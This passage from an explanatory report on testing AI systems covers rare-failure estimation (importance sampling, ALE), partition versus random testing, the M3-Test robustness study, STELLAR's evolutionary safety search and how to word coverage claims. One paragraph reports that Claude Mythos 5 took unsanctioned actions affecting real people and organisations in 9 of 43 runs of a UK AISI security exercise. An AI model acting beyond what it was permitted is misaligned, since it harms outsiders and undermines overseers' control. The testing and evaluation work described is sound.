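4. Mix some of *P* back in, so that every version keeps some chance of selection.
5. Sample *N* versions from the result and estimate the failure rate as

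(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*Z*ᵢ) *P*(*Z*ᵢ)/*Q*(*Z*ᵢ).

Here *Z*ᵢ is a version of the problem, and *f* is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The ratio *P*/*Q* weights each result, as the stratum weights do. If *Q* selects a version 50 times as often as *P* does, a failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

The method saves runs when failures cluster, as they did in many of these problems. In a problem about a juggler, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue golf balls was 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling for the same precision. The median reduction was much smaller, about 4.6 times across 17 pairs of model and problem, with the largest votes and the least of *P* mixed back in. For one pair there was no reduction.

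A failure in this study means the majority answer over several runs (up to 24) was wrong. Voting filters out occasional mistakes that a user who asks only once would still see. The precise estimates are mostly for failure rates of one in 10,000 or higher, although the "five-nines" in the title means one failure in 100,000.

If failures are scattered evenly, sampling from *Q* cannot do much better than sampling from *P*, and the tester has wasted some effort. Missing a cluster of failures in the early rounds is worse. *Q* then concentrates on the clusters already found, and the missed one may get only a tenth as many tests as under uniform sampling, so both the estimate and its margin of error can be too low. Kim and colleagues reported savings only for settings in which about 99 per cent of the intervals contained the true rate. They knew the true rate because they had already run every version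 many times, and a tester without that knowledge cannot check whether the intervals are reliable.

Angell and colleagues apply the same weighting to a model's responses instead of its inputs. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which a firm that rents a commercial model does not have.

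### Exaggerating a failure to measure it

Developers often train a model further to suppress a failure, and may then be unable to tell whether the training worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the example of a model that writes code to compare two secret tokens. The code should take the same time whatever the tokens are, but the model sometimes writes a plain equality test, whose timing can leak information. Two thousand runs typically contain no such failure, either before or after the extra training. Their method, ALE, runs the training in reverse until the failure becomes common:

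1. **Amplify.** For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), compare its probability in the original model *M* and the trained model *N*, and push the probabilities away from *N*:

   log *p*_α = log *p*_M + α(log *p*_M − log *p*_N) − log *Z*.

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Higher values exaggerate what the training suppressed.

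2. **Locate.** Run the model at several values of α without judging the outputs, and measure how far its probabilities have moved from the original. Use this to choose a value, α\*, at which failures should be common but not yet close to 100 per cent.

3. **Estimate.** Judge about 1,000 runs at α\*. The share that fail gives the failure rate there, and the token probabilities in the failed runs show how quickly the rate changes with α. Extend a straight line for the logarithm of the rate back to 0 and −1.

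In the token example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at α = 4.5, or 12 per cent. The trained model is five and a half steps below that. It would fail about 6 times in 100,000 if each step down divided the rate by four, but fewer than 2 times in 100,000 if each step divided it by five. A modest error in the slope therefore changes the estimate more than threefold.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts from much larger samples. Of these, 37 were within a factor of three, including some for rates below one in 10,000. Of the other four, one was about five times too high and another about eight times too low.

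ALE's estimate is accurate only if the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line from α\* to the trained model, and the tester can measure any bend only near α\*. The method also needs the token probabilities of both models. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code. Each estimate is for a fixed prompt, so to get a failure rate for real use, a tester would have to combine estimates for many prompts drawn from the operational distribution.

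### How far these estimates can be checked

Checking an estimate requires a known failure rate, which usually comes from running the system until it has failed often enough to measure the rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows how hard this is when failures are rare. It uses reference rates that earlier researchers obtained by running small models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. A model "failed" when it gave a particular token the highest probability of coming next. For a rate of one in a billion, even this many inputs produce only about four failures, so the reference rate has a standard error of 48 per cent of its value.

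Those models had one to four layers, which made billions of runs practical. An agent that took one second per run would need 136 years to complete as many. The other methods have been checked directly only at much higher failure rates. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries per substance, and some of the direct counts for ALE include only five to eight failures. At failure rates too low to measure by direct counting, a tester has to trust that the method's assumption still holds.

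Even with good references, the best method depends on how the tester scores errors. Parulekar and Liu compared a new method of theirs with an older one that tends to overestimate. The new method did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, while the older one did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Two other methods often estimated the rarest rates as exactly zero, which a careless reader could mistake for proof of safety. Parulekar and Liu call their method "not a formal safety-certification method". The zero-failure limit is much weaker than any of these estimates, but it doesn't require assuming the shape of an unobserved curve.

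### When a limit expires

A limit on the failure rate applies only to one system under one pattern of use. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the firm's mail consists of fake invoices of a certain kind, and the agent pays every one. A random sample of 2,000 messages has about a 14 per cent chance of containing none of them. If it contains none and the agent handles everything else correctly, all the tests pass, and the limit of 0.15 per cent is true. But once the fraudsters notice that the invoices work, they send more. When the invoices reach 5 per cent of the mail, the unchanged agent fails 5 per cent of the time.

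If only the shares of known strata change, the tester can keep the old results and put the new shares into the weighted formula. A new kind of message requires new tests. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

After a model is updated, earlier tests no longer support a limit on the failure rate in any stratum. Changing the settings can have the same effect. When Larsen raised the temperature from 0 to 1.0, the share of requests on which Llama's verdict varied between seeds rose from 5 to 24 per cent. Showing that a new version fails less often takes more tests than setting an upper limit on its failure rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

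Strict limits are especially hard to keep up to date. At five seconds per test, the 299,572 passes needed for a limit of one in 100,000 take 17 days on a single copy of the agent. If the supplier replaced the model every two weeks, each version would be replaced before the tester had finished establishing its limit.

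## How the choice of sample changes the failures found

A tester has to draw tests from real use to estimate how often the email agent fails, but one who wants failures to repair can draw them from anywhere, and does best to draw them from where the agent fails most. Researchers have compared ways of choosing such tests since the 1980s, first on conventional programs and recently on AI systems. In one recent experiment, changing only the choice of 25 tests nearly doubled the number of faulty requests they exposed.

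### Random tests and tests from every group

In partition testing, the tester divides the inputs into non-overlapping groups and takes at least one test from each. In random testing, the tester chooses inputs without regard to groups. In most of the comparisons below, "random" means that every input is equally likely to be chosen, however often it occurs in use.

Suppose a program accepts 10,000 inputs and fails on 100 of them, and the tester can run only 100 tests. Each random test passes with probability 0.99, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Suppose the tester instead divides the inputs into a block of 100 and a block of 9,900, and runs 50 tests on each. If the small block holds all the failures, every input in it fails, so the first test there finds one. If the large block holds them, only the 50 tests there can find one, and each fails with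 probability 100/9,900. The chance of finding at least one failure is then 40 per cent, well below that of random testing.

| Where the 100 failing inputs are | 100 random tests | 50 tests in each block | 1 test in the small block, 99 in the large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the small block | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| All in the large block | 63% | 40% | 63% |
| 10 in the small block, 90 in the large | 63% | 99.7% | 64% |

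In the last column, each block's share of the tests equals its share of the inputs, and the result is never worse than with random testing. According to *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and Tse, 1997), Weyuker and Jeng proved in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (1991) that partition testing is at least as good as random testing when all blocks have the same size and get the same number of tests. Later work extended this to blocks of any size, as long as the number of tests in each block is proportional to its size.

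The proof is short. If group *i* has failure rate *p*ᵢ and gets *n*ᵢ of the *n* tests, all the tests pass with probability

Π (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*ᵢ.

The *n*th root of this product is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' pass rates. With proportional allocation, the arithmetic mean with the same weights is 1 − *p*, the pass rate of the whole program. A geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so the chance of missing every failure is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance under random testing.

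Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, add that only proportional allocation is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures lie. A tester who gives a group more than its share of tests is assuming that failures are common there, and does worse than random testing if they all lie elsewhere. But the gain from proportional allocation is modest. In programs with planted faults, dividing the inputs into equal groups and taking one test from each improved on random testing by about 7.5 per cent on average.

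### Why grouping alone adds little

Before these proofs, Duran and Ntafos (1984) simulated both methods in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* and concluded that random testing may often be more cost effective. Many testers found this hard to believe, since random testing uses almost no knowledge of the program, so Hamlet and Taylor (1990) repeated the simulation with many variations in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*.

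In the original set-up, partition testing takes one test from each of 25 groups. Each group has a 2 per cent chance of having a failure rate above 98 per cent; otherwise its failure rate is below 5 per cent. In one set of Hamlet and Taylor's runs, partition testing found a failure 75 per cent of the time and random testing 66 per cent. They report that 32 random tests do as well as the 25 chosen by group, so grouping is worthwhile only if it adds less than 28 per cent to the cost of each test. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* generalises this comparison by modelling the analysis cost above which even an ideal systematic method is less efficient than random testing.

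The original simulation may have been unfair to partition testing. Its programs failed on about 4 per cent of inputs, far too often for released software, and its groups were unrelated to where failures were likely. Hamlet and Taylor tried another version with 24 "hidden" groups, which random tests seldom reach. When the overall failure rate was low, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden group had at least a 1 per cent chance of failing on every input. If that chance was only 0.1 per cent, random testing was better.

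They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage from running more tests where failures are likely. Whether all the inputs in a group behaved alike mattered much less, although testers usually design groups with that aim. In the last row of the table, for example, the small block contains only a tenth of the failures and 90 per cent of its inputs work correctly, yet giving it half the tests makes finding a failure almost certain.

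*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defends partition testing and calls some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency incorrect. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the result depends on how well the tester guesses where the failures are. Hamlet and Taylor themselves proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that have failed before, that changed late in the design or that the least experienced programmer wrote.

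All these comparisons count a suite as successful if it finds at least one failure. Chan and colleagues point out that a tester could maximise the chance of success by taking every test from the group with the highest failure rate, but would then find no faults in the other groups.

### Running all 400 combinations for every question

Testers of AI systems often have results from the same tests on earlier models, so they can base their suspicions about failures on data. Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much such results help in *M3-Test*. They asked models questions about pictures and damaged both the picture and the question, using the 400 combinations described earlier in the discussion of pairwise guarantees. Because they ran all 400 for every question, they could work out which failures any smaller suite would have missed.

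The five kinds of image damage are blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness changes and contrast changes. The five kinds of text damage are typing errors, letters replaced by those on neighbouring keys, misread characters such as "3" for "e", stray spaces or punctuation, and odd capitals. Each kind has four strengths. The text edits don't change negations, numbers or short words. Two annotators checked 300 edited questions and found the meaning intact in all of them.

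The 1,500 questions came in equal parts from three public collections. Wan and Wang gave them to four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 441 versions of every question: the original, 20 with only the picture damaged, 20 with only the question damaged, and 400 with both damaged. This produced 2.6 million answers. A rule accepted answers that matched a reference exactly, and a small language model judged the rest.

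They then kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 single-channel tests, which damage only the picture or only the question. If the model and the judge are consistent, any failure among the 400 joint tests must therefore come from the combination. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answers "Black" when only the picture is slightly blurred and when only the question contains misread characters, but "Brown" when both happen.

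| Model | Questions that pass all 40 single-channel tests | Of these, questions that fail at least one joint test | Joint runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 89 (61%) | 1.0% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 117 (21%) | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 155 (29%) | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 170 (26%) | 0.4% |

In the two Qwen rows, more than a quarter of the questions fail at least once, although fewer than 0.6 per cent of the joint runs fail. The figures differ because each question has 400 joint runs. Qwen2.5-VL's 540 questions account for 216,000 joint runs, of which 1,111 failed. Those failures could have been confined to three questions or spread across all 540. If they had fallen at random, they would have affected about 87 per cent of the questions. They affected 29 per cent, with an average of seven failures per affected question, so some questions are much more fragile than others.

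The share of failing runs is low partly because many edits change nothing. A short question may have no word that the edit selects. Only about 55 per cent of the joint runs for Qwen2.5-VL's 540 questions changed both the picture and the text, and 0.9 per cent of those runs failed.

### What a passing suite leaves behind

Wan and Wang use two measures to describe a reduced suite. Call a question affected if it fails at least one of the 400 joint tests. Then

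discovery = affected questions that the suite exposes / all affected questions,

residual failure = affected questions that pass the suite / all questions that pass the suite.

A natural suite is the 25 combinations that pair each kind of image damage with each kind of text damage, both at maximum strength. For Qwen2.5-VL, these tests expose 92 of the 155 affected questions, so discovery is 59 per cent. The other 448 of the 540 questions pass, including 63 affected ones, so residual failure is 63/448, or 14 per cent.

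| Suite | Qwen2.5-VL: discovery | Qwen2.5-VL: residual failure | Qwen3-VL: discovery | Qwen3-VL: residual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint tests | 0% | 29% | 0% | 26% |
| 25 tests at maximum strength | 59% | 14% | 63% | 11% |
| 100 tests with equal strengths | 78% | 8% | 78% | 7% |

The suite of 100 tests includes every pairing at all four strengths, but always uses the same strength for the picture and the question. It has four times as many tests as a suite that tries each pairing once, yet about one in 13 accepted questions still has a failure that it did not expose.

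Discovery is the better measure for comparing suites on one model. Residual failure also depends on the model, since even a useless suite would leave no residual failure if the model never failed. A buyer deciding whether to accept a model may care more about residual failure, because it describes the requests that passed.

A question can pass at maximum damage and fail under milder damage, partly because Wan and Wang made only one damaged version of each picture and question at each strength. A typing error at strength 3 can fall in a different word from the errors at strength 4, and a picture can become darker at one strength and brighter at another. For Qwen2.5-VL, tests with image damage at strength 4 and text damage at strength 3 exposed more than half the questions that the maximum-strength tests had missed. Many of these questions might also have failed at maximum strength if the typing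 errors had fallen in different places. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of strength from the effect of the particular edit.

### Which 25 tests find the most

Wan and Wang next compared five ways of choosing 25 joint tests:

- **Uniform:** choose at random from all the distinct joint inputs.
- **Pairwise:** use a covering array of 25 tests on four factors (the kind and strength of the image damage and of the text damage). The result is an average over 64 such arrays.
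- **Strongest first:** begin with the highest combined strength and work down.
- **Same model's history:** begin with the combinations that caused the most failures when the same model answered questions about other pictures.
- **Other models' history:** do the same with the results of the other three models, again on other pictures.

| Discovery with 25 tests | Uniform | Pairwise | Strongest first | Same model's history | Other models' history |
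|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 70% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 68% | 78% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 81% | 80% |

The strongest-first figures are higher than the discovery rates for the 25 maximum-strength tests because the tester skips duplicates in this comparison. If an edit produces an input that has already been tested, the tester moves on to the next combination and still runs 25 different tests.

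Uniform sampling does fairly well because most affected questions fail on several joint inputs. A typical question has about 220 distinct joint inputs. If ten of them fail, 25 random tests have a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but if only one fails, the chance is 11 per cent.

The pairwise arrays did better than uniform sampling and worse than strongest-first testing on every model. Each array pairs every kind of image damage with every kind of text damage, but it spreads the tests over all four strengths, including mild ones that seldom cause failures. Even the best of the 64 arrays did slightly worse than strongest-first testing. The average also overstates how well the arrays did. Many edits change nothing, so some of an array's tests are duplicates, and the comparison replaces each duplicate with the strongest combination not yet tried. Perhaps ten of the 25 tests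 credited to each array therefore came from the strongest-first order.

Testing in the order learned from other models found about 80 per cent of the affected questions for both Qwen models, 12 to 15 percentage points more than strongest-first testing. It cut residual failure after 25 tests from 12.3 to 7.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and from 10.1 to 6.5 per cent for Qwen3-VL. The gain was 11 points for LLaVA and 5 points for BLIP-2, though the BLIP-2 gain was too small to distinguish from chance with only 89 affected questions. This is suspicion testing based on a written record instead of a programmer's unease. For example, blur combined with neighbouring-key errors had the highest failure rate in both Qwen models.

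The first ten tests in the learned order found about 70 per cent of the affected Qwen questions, compared with about 30 per cent for the first ten in strongest-first order. That gap probably exaggerates the value of the record. All 25 maximum-strength combinations tie for first place in the strongest-first order, and Wan and Wang break ties alphabetically, so the first ten tests are likely to cover only some of the kinds of damage. A tester who shuffled the ties would probably do better without running more tests.

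Creating the record also takes many model calls. Collecting the other models' results took 327,000 to 420,000 calls, and applying a learned order to 300 new questions took another 10,000 to 13,000, including the single-channel tests. Running every distinct version of those 300 questions on the new model would take about 77,000 calls, so a tester with no past results is better off running them all. The learned order makes sense for a company that has already tested earlier models in full and expects to test many more.

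It also works only if new models fail in the same places as old ones. That held for image and text damage in these small models, but Anthropic's reruns of its security incidents suggest it may not hold for agents.

### How reliable the failures are

A joint failure could be a random error by the model or a mistake by the judge. Wan and Wang checked for random errors by rerunning every joint failure of the two Qwen models and an equal number of passing runs. About 90 per cent of the failures recurred, while 0.3 per cent of the passing runs failed on the rerun for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL. Each model had passed 63 questions at maximum strength but failed them elsewhere. On the rerun, Qwen2.5-VL failed 59 of its 63 again and Qwen3-VL failed 55. Counting only these repeated failures would lower residual failure from 14 to 13 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and from 11 to 10 per cent for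 Qwen3-VL.

Even if only a small percentage of passing runs would fail on a second attempt, that could mean many more failures, because there are so many passing runs. The passing runs that were repeated came from affected questions, which have about 61,000 passing joint runs for Qwen2.5-VL. If 0.27 per cent of those would fail on a second attempt, a complete rerun would add about 160 failures to the original 1,111. This estimate is based on only three runs that changed from pass to fail. Wan and Wang did not rerun the questions that had no failures, so the number of affected questions might rise or fall in a second full trial.

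To check the judge, the researchers themselves reviewed 71 failures, nearly all those that were the only failure for their question, because a mistake there would affect the results most. They upheld 57 (80 per cent) as valid joint failures after resolving disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format. If a fifth of Qwen2.5-VL's 37 single-failure questions are not affected, the share of affected questions falls only from 29 to 27 per cent. Grading meaning alone, without the instruction to be brief, also made little difference, and residual failure after the maximum-strength tests was between 11 and 15 per cent. The judge belongs to the same family of models as two of the four it graded.

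The percentages also depend on the set of image and text damage tested. With three kinds of each instead of five, the share of affected questions would average 16 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 15 per cent for Qwen3-VL. More kinds of damage, or several realizations of each, would very likely push the shares above the reported 29 and 26 per cent. A residual failure of 14 per cent covers only failures known to exist among these 400 combinations and sets no upper limit on failures outside them.

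The larger figure is also not a failure rate in use. If all 400 combinations were equally common, Qwen2.5-VL would answer about 1 in 200 requests incorrectly across the 540 questions. Real photographs and typing errors are distributed differently, and Wan and Wang did not try to measure that distribution. The larger figure matters when the same request arrives in many forms, or when a single failure is unacceptable.

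### Why average accuracy looked predictable

Average accuracy in M3-Test is easy to predict, so these results need not conflict with those of TestifAI, which predicted average accuracy under three kinds of damage from tests with one or two. If the two kinds of damage in M3-Test act independently, accuracy under both should be roughly the square of the average single-channel accuracy, divided by the accuracy on undamaged inputs.

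| Model | Accuracy, undamaged | Accuracy, one channel damaged | Both damaged, predicted | Both damaged, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33% | 40.00% | 38.71% | 38.58% |
| LLaVA | 69.13% | 67.90% | 66.69% | 66.63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.47% | 69.38% | 67.35% | 67.28% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.60% | 74.28% | 72.98% | 72.96% |

The largest error is 0.13 percentage points. A tester who looked only at averages would find no sign of interaction between the picture and the question. Yet with Qwen2.5-VL, 29 per cent of the questions that passed every single-channel test failed at least one joint test.

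An average shows how many answers were wrong, but not which ones. Wan and Wang illustrate this with four questions. Image damage alone causes wrong answers to the third and fourth, and text damage alone causes wrong answers to the second and fourth, so only the first passes both tests. Under joint damage, one model might answer the first and third correctly, while another answers the second and third correctly. Both have an accuracy of 50 per cent, but the second model fails the first question, the only one that passed both single-channel tests and that an acceptance test would have approved.

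Averages hide the same kind of loss when a company replaces a model. Qwen3-VL is more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL in every column of the table. But of the 385 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in all 441 versions, Qwen3-VL answered 78 incorrectly in at least one version. A user who relied on the older model for those questions could find the newer one worse.

### Letting earlier failures guide the search

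An order learned from past models is fixed before testing begins. A search can instead use each result to choose the next test. Sorokin and colleagues, whose in-car assistant and safety tests appeared earlier, built their tool STELLAR around an evolutionary algorithm, which treats combinations of features somewhat like organisms that breed:

1. Pick 20 combinations of features at random and have a language model turn each into a request.
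2. Send the requests to the system under test and have a judge score the answers. In the safety tests, 0 means unsafe and 1 means safe.
3. Favour the combinations with the lowest scores as parents.
4. Swap features between parents. "Italian restaurant, rated 4" and "German bar, rated 5" might produce "German restaurant, rated 4" and "Italian bar, rated 5".
5. Change a few features at random. In the safety tests, each of the eight features changes with a probability of 12 per cent, so a new combination has about one change.
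6. Run the new requests, keep the best 20 combinations and repeat until time runs out.

STELLAR searches for worse answers, whereas Rihani's search targets chosen combinations of outputs. Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random sampling and with a combinatorial method that covers sets of four feature values. In the safety tests, they also compared it with ASTRAL, an earlier tool that covers every combination of its features. ASTRAL kept its own smaller set of features because covering every combination of the larger set would have been impractical. Its results therefore reflect both the choice of features and the sampling method.

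Each method had two hours per run for the safety tests and three for the navigation tests. STELLAR found the most failures on every system. In the safety tests, its failure rate per request ranged from 27 per cent for GPT-5-Chat to 80 per cent for the small model Mistral 7B, and averaged 2.2 times the rate of the best competing method. In the navigation tests, its rate ranged from 24 to 39 per cent and averaged 2.5 times the competitors' rate.

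The other methods differed little. ASTRAL beat random and four-way sampling on only two of the six models in the safety tests. Covering combinations of features evenly was therefore about as effective at finding failures as choosing them at random. This fits the older finding that dividing inputs into groups helps only when the tester knows where failures are likely, which STELLAR learned during the test.

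Some of STELLAR's lead may come from errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was far from perfect on labelled examples. A search that favours low scores will find more unsafe answers, but also more safe answers that the judge wrongly scores low. If a certain style of request tends to cause these errors, the search will produce more requests in that style, while random sampling will not. After the search, a separate yes-or-no verdict decided which safety tests counted as failures, but it came from the same model and could contain the same errors. A human check of a sample of failures from each method would show how much these errors affect the comparison.

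### More failures or more kinds of failure

Fifty failures with the same cause may help a developer no more than one. Sorokin and colleagues therefore pooled the failures from all methods, grouped similar ones into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached.

| System | STELLAR | ASTRAL | Four-way | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 56% | 89% | 89% |
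| Safety: Mistral 7B | 82% | 58% | 90% | 92% |
| Safety: DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 65% | 88% | 89% |
| Safety: small Qwen model | 86% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| Safety: GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | 91% | 93% |
| Safety: GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Navigation, public data: GPT-5-Chat | 96% | not run | 88% | 87% |
| Navigation, BMW's system: GPT-5-Chat | 99% | not run | 95% | 96% |

On four of the six models in the safety tests, random and four-way sampling reached more clusters than STELLAR, although they found far fewer failures. Once an evolutionary search finds a combination that produces failures, it spends much of its time testing similar combinations. Sorokin and colleagues point out that the simpler methods did well mainly on weaker models, where failures are easy to find. That explanation fits Mistral 7B but seems not to fit DeepSeek-V3, which is a large model. On GPT-5-Chat, which failed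 least often, STELLAR reached the most clusters in all three tests. The clusters group similar requests, so two clusters may have the same underlying cause.

For BMW's own system, the researchers also sorted failures by what went wrong, such as an incorrect rating, a misread place name or an empty answer. An expert with seven years of experience said that earlier testing had not found two of the nine types. STELLAR produced between 48 and 91 per cent of the failures of each type, and random or four-way sampling produced the rest. STELLAR therefore found more examples of each type, but no type that the other two methods had both missed.

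A raw count of failures can mislead because many of them may be duplicates. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) tested game-playing and control agents with two fuzzers, which repeatedly alter earlier tests, and with samples spread evenly over each factor's range. In a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, the fuzzers averaged 183 and 268 failures, of which only 9 and 17 were distinct. The even samples recorded 54, all distinct. They also found more distinct failures than either fuzzer in three of the other four simulations, although the fuzzers ran many more tests.

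In the fifth simulation, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. One fuzzer found over 200,000 distinct failures, and the even samples found about 6,800. Mehta and colleagues also used a separate planner to check whether each of their own tasks was possible. For the standard agent, all of the roughly 6,800 failures were on tasks that no agent could have completed. A high failure count can therefore reflect impossible tests as well as repeated ones.

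### Why a search's failure share is not a failure rate

STELLAR's 27 per cent for GPT-5-Chat is the share of its tests that produced unsafe answers, not the share of all requests that would. Every request in those tests concerned a harmful subject, and the search then concentrated on the combinations that had produced unsafe answers. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, a search that found the block of 100 failing inputs halfway through its 100 tests could spend the last 50 there. Half of its tests would fail, although the program fails on only 1 per cent of its inputs.

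Importance sampling can correct for such a bias because the tester knows how much more likely it made each input. An evolutionary search does not provide these probabilities, because the requests it tries depend on every earlier score, on random changes and on how the language model words each combination. The tester therefore cannot reweight the results to match real use, and running the search for longer does not remove the bias.

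A tester can still use the failure share to compare two versions of a model using the same search and budget, as with the number of successful attacks in red teaming. An unlucky starting point may affect the result for one version, so the comparison needs several runs. Sorokin and colleagues averaged over six.

*Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults to remove, from operational testing, which assesses how reliable the software already is. Finding more faults does not always make a system much more reliable. Suppose the email agent has one fault that affects one message in 200, and 20 others that each affect one message in a million. If a search exposes all 20 rare faults but misses the common one, repairing them leaves the failure rate at about 0.5 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 real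 messages has a 99 per cent chance of exposing the common fault, and repairing it removes nearly all failures.

The comparison changes if one of the rare faults empties the firm's bank account. Random messages would take years to reveal it, but a tester who suspects it can test the dangerous combination directly. Hamlet and Taylor regard partition testing as the only way to test for such catastrophic failures.

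They also warn against reusing those tests as evidence of reliability after the developer fixes the faults, because the tests are then no more likely than any others to reveal the remaining faults.

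## What a coverage claim can and cannot state

After the developer repairs the email agent's known faults, the tester runs new tests. Thirty together cover every allowed pair of values, and another 2,000 use messages picked at random from last year's mail. All of them pass. The owner now wants a sentence about the agent to show the firm's insurer. The possible sentences differ in how much the insurer has to take on trust.

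### Five claims about one agent

| Claim | A wording that evidence could support | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| These tests passed | "This version of the agent passed these 30 tests, under these preconditions, as judged by this check." | "The agent handles suppliers' emails correctly." |
| Every listed combination of *t* values ran | "The tests included each of the 273 pairs of values that our input model allows." | "We tested every combination." |
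| The failure rate is below a limit | "On mail like last year's, the agent makes detectable errors in less than 0.15 per cent of messages, at 95 per cent confidence." | "The agent is 99.85 per cent reliable." |
| No failure from *t* or fewer listed factors remains | "No pair of listed values makes the agent fail detectably on more than 5 per cent of the emails we generate, at 95 per cent confidence." | "We have eliminated pairwise failures." |
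| The agent is safe | "For these uses and these named harms, we judge the risk low enough, for the reasons set out here." | "Testing has shown that the agent is safe." |

The claims are ordered roughly from fewest assumptions to most, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. An agent could fail on a pair of values that occurs once in a million messages and still have a failure rate well under the limit. Another agent could have no pairwise failures and still fail on a tenth of its messages because of three values that often occur together.

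To show that the tests passed, the tester needs a log of every run, including discarded ones, with its input, actual preconditions, output and verdict. If the tester reruns each failing test up to four times and keeps any pass, a test that fails half the time will be recorded as a pass 97 per cent of the time. The claim that the system "handles suppliers' emails correctly" also assumes that untried emails would turn out the same way.

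A coverage claim should state the preconditions of the test. In a security exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general release models. The claim "Mythos 5 oversteps in 21 per cent of security exercises" would omit both conditions. Reporting a clean result without mentioning that internet access was off would mislead in the other direction, because the model would have had no way to affect anyone outside the test.

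Pairwise coverage is the easiest of these claims to check, because anyone with the input model and the list of tests can count the covered pairs with a short program, without access to the agent. "We tested every combination" is a claim about full combinations, and thirty tests cover about 0.5 per cent of those. It is also true only if the input model lists everything that matters.

The limit on the failure rate comes from the zero-failure formula, so it is valid only if the test messages are independent and drawn from real use. Calling the system "99.85 per cent reliable" presents the highest failure rate that the tests could not rule out as an estimate. It also leaves out the condition "mail like last year's", which amounts to assuming that suppliers and fraudsters won't change their habits.

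Thirty passing tests would rule out pairwise failures only if every premise behind covering arrays held, including the premise that a faulty pair fails every time. With a language model, the tester can instead check whether any pair fails more often than a chosen rate. Running 59 different arrays, with the values reshuffled and a new email for each test, takes 1,770 tests and tries each pair at least 59 times. If some pair made the agent fail on more than 5 per cent of emails generated this way, the chance of all 1,770 tests passing would be below 5 per cent. The tester needs no extra tests to make this claim about all 273 pairs, because a second faulty pair would only make it less likely that every test passes. The claim still covers only the listed factors and the kind of email that the tester generates.

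Passing tests alone, however many there are, cannot establish that the agent is safe. The owner also needs a list of the harms that matter, some idea of who might attack the agent, a way to stop or reverse a wrong payment, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Anyone who says "testing has shown that the agent is safe" is assuming that the list of harms is complete and that the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests.

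In a June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR (2026), a group that evaluates frontier models, separated its test results from its judgement. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR reported that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks and would have to develop more hard ones. It still judged that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and it named the other evidence it had used, including the trend from earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

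### What a reader needs to check a claim

A short sheet would let the insurer check most of what the owner might say about the agent:

| Item | Entry for the email agent |
|---|---|
| Factors and values | Nine factors with two to four values each, listed in full |
| Exclusions | No bill or reminder without an amount; no false payment confirmation for a read-only agent |
| Strength and coverage | *t* = 2; 273 of 273 allowed pairs |
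| Realizations and runs | One email for each test in the array, one run per email |
| How the tester chose the inputs | Array: a program generated it. Failure rate: 2,000 messages picked at random from last year's mail |
| Oracle | Compares the mock bank's record with the bill; caught all 60 payment errors planted to test it |
| Version | Model and release date, standing instructions, temperature, tools |
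| Failures found and fixed | Three in the first round, all repaired; the tester then drew new messages |

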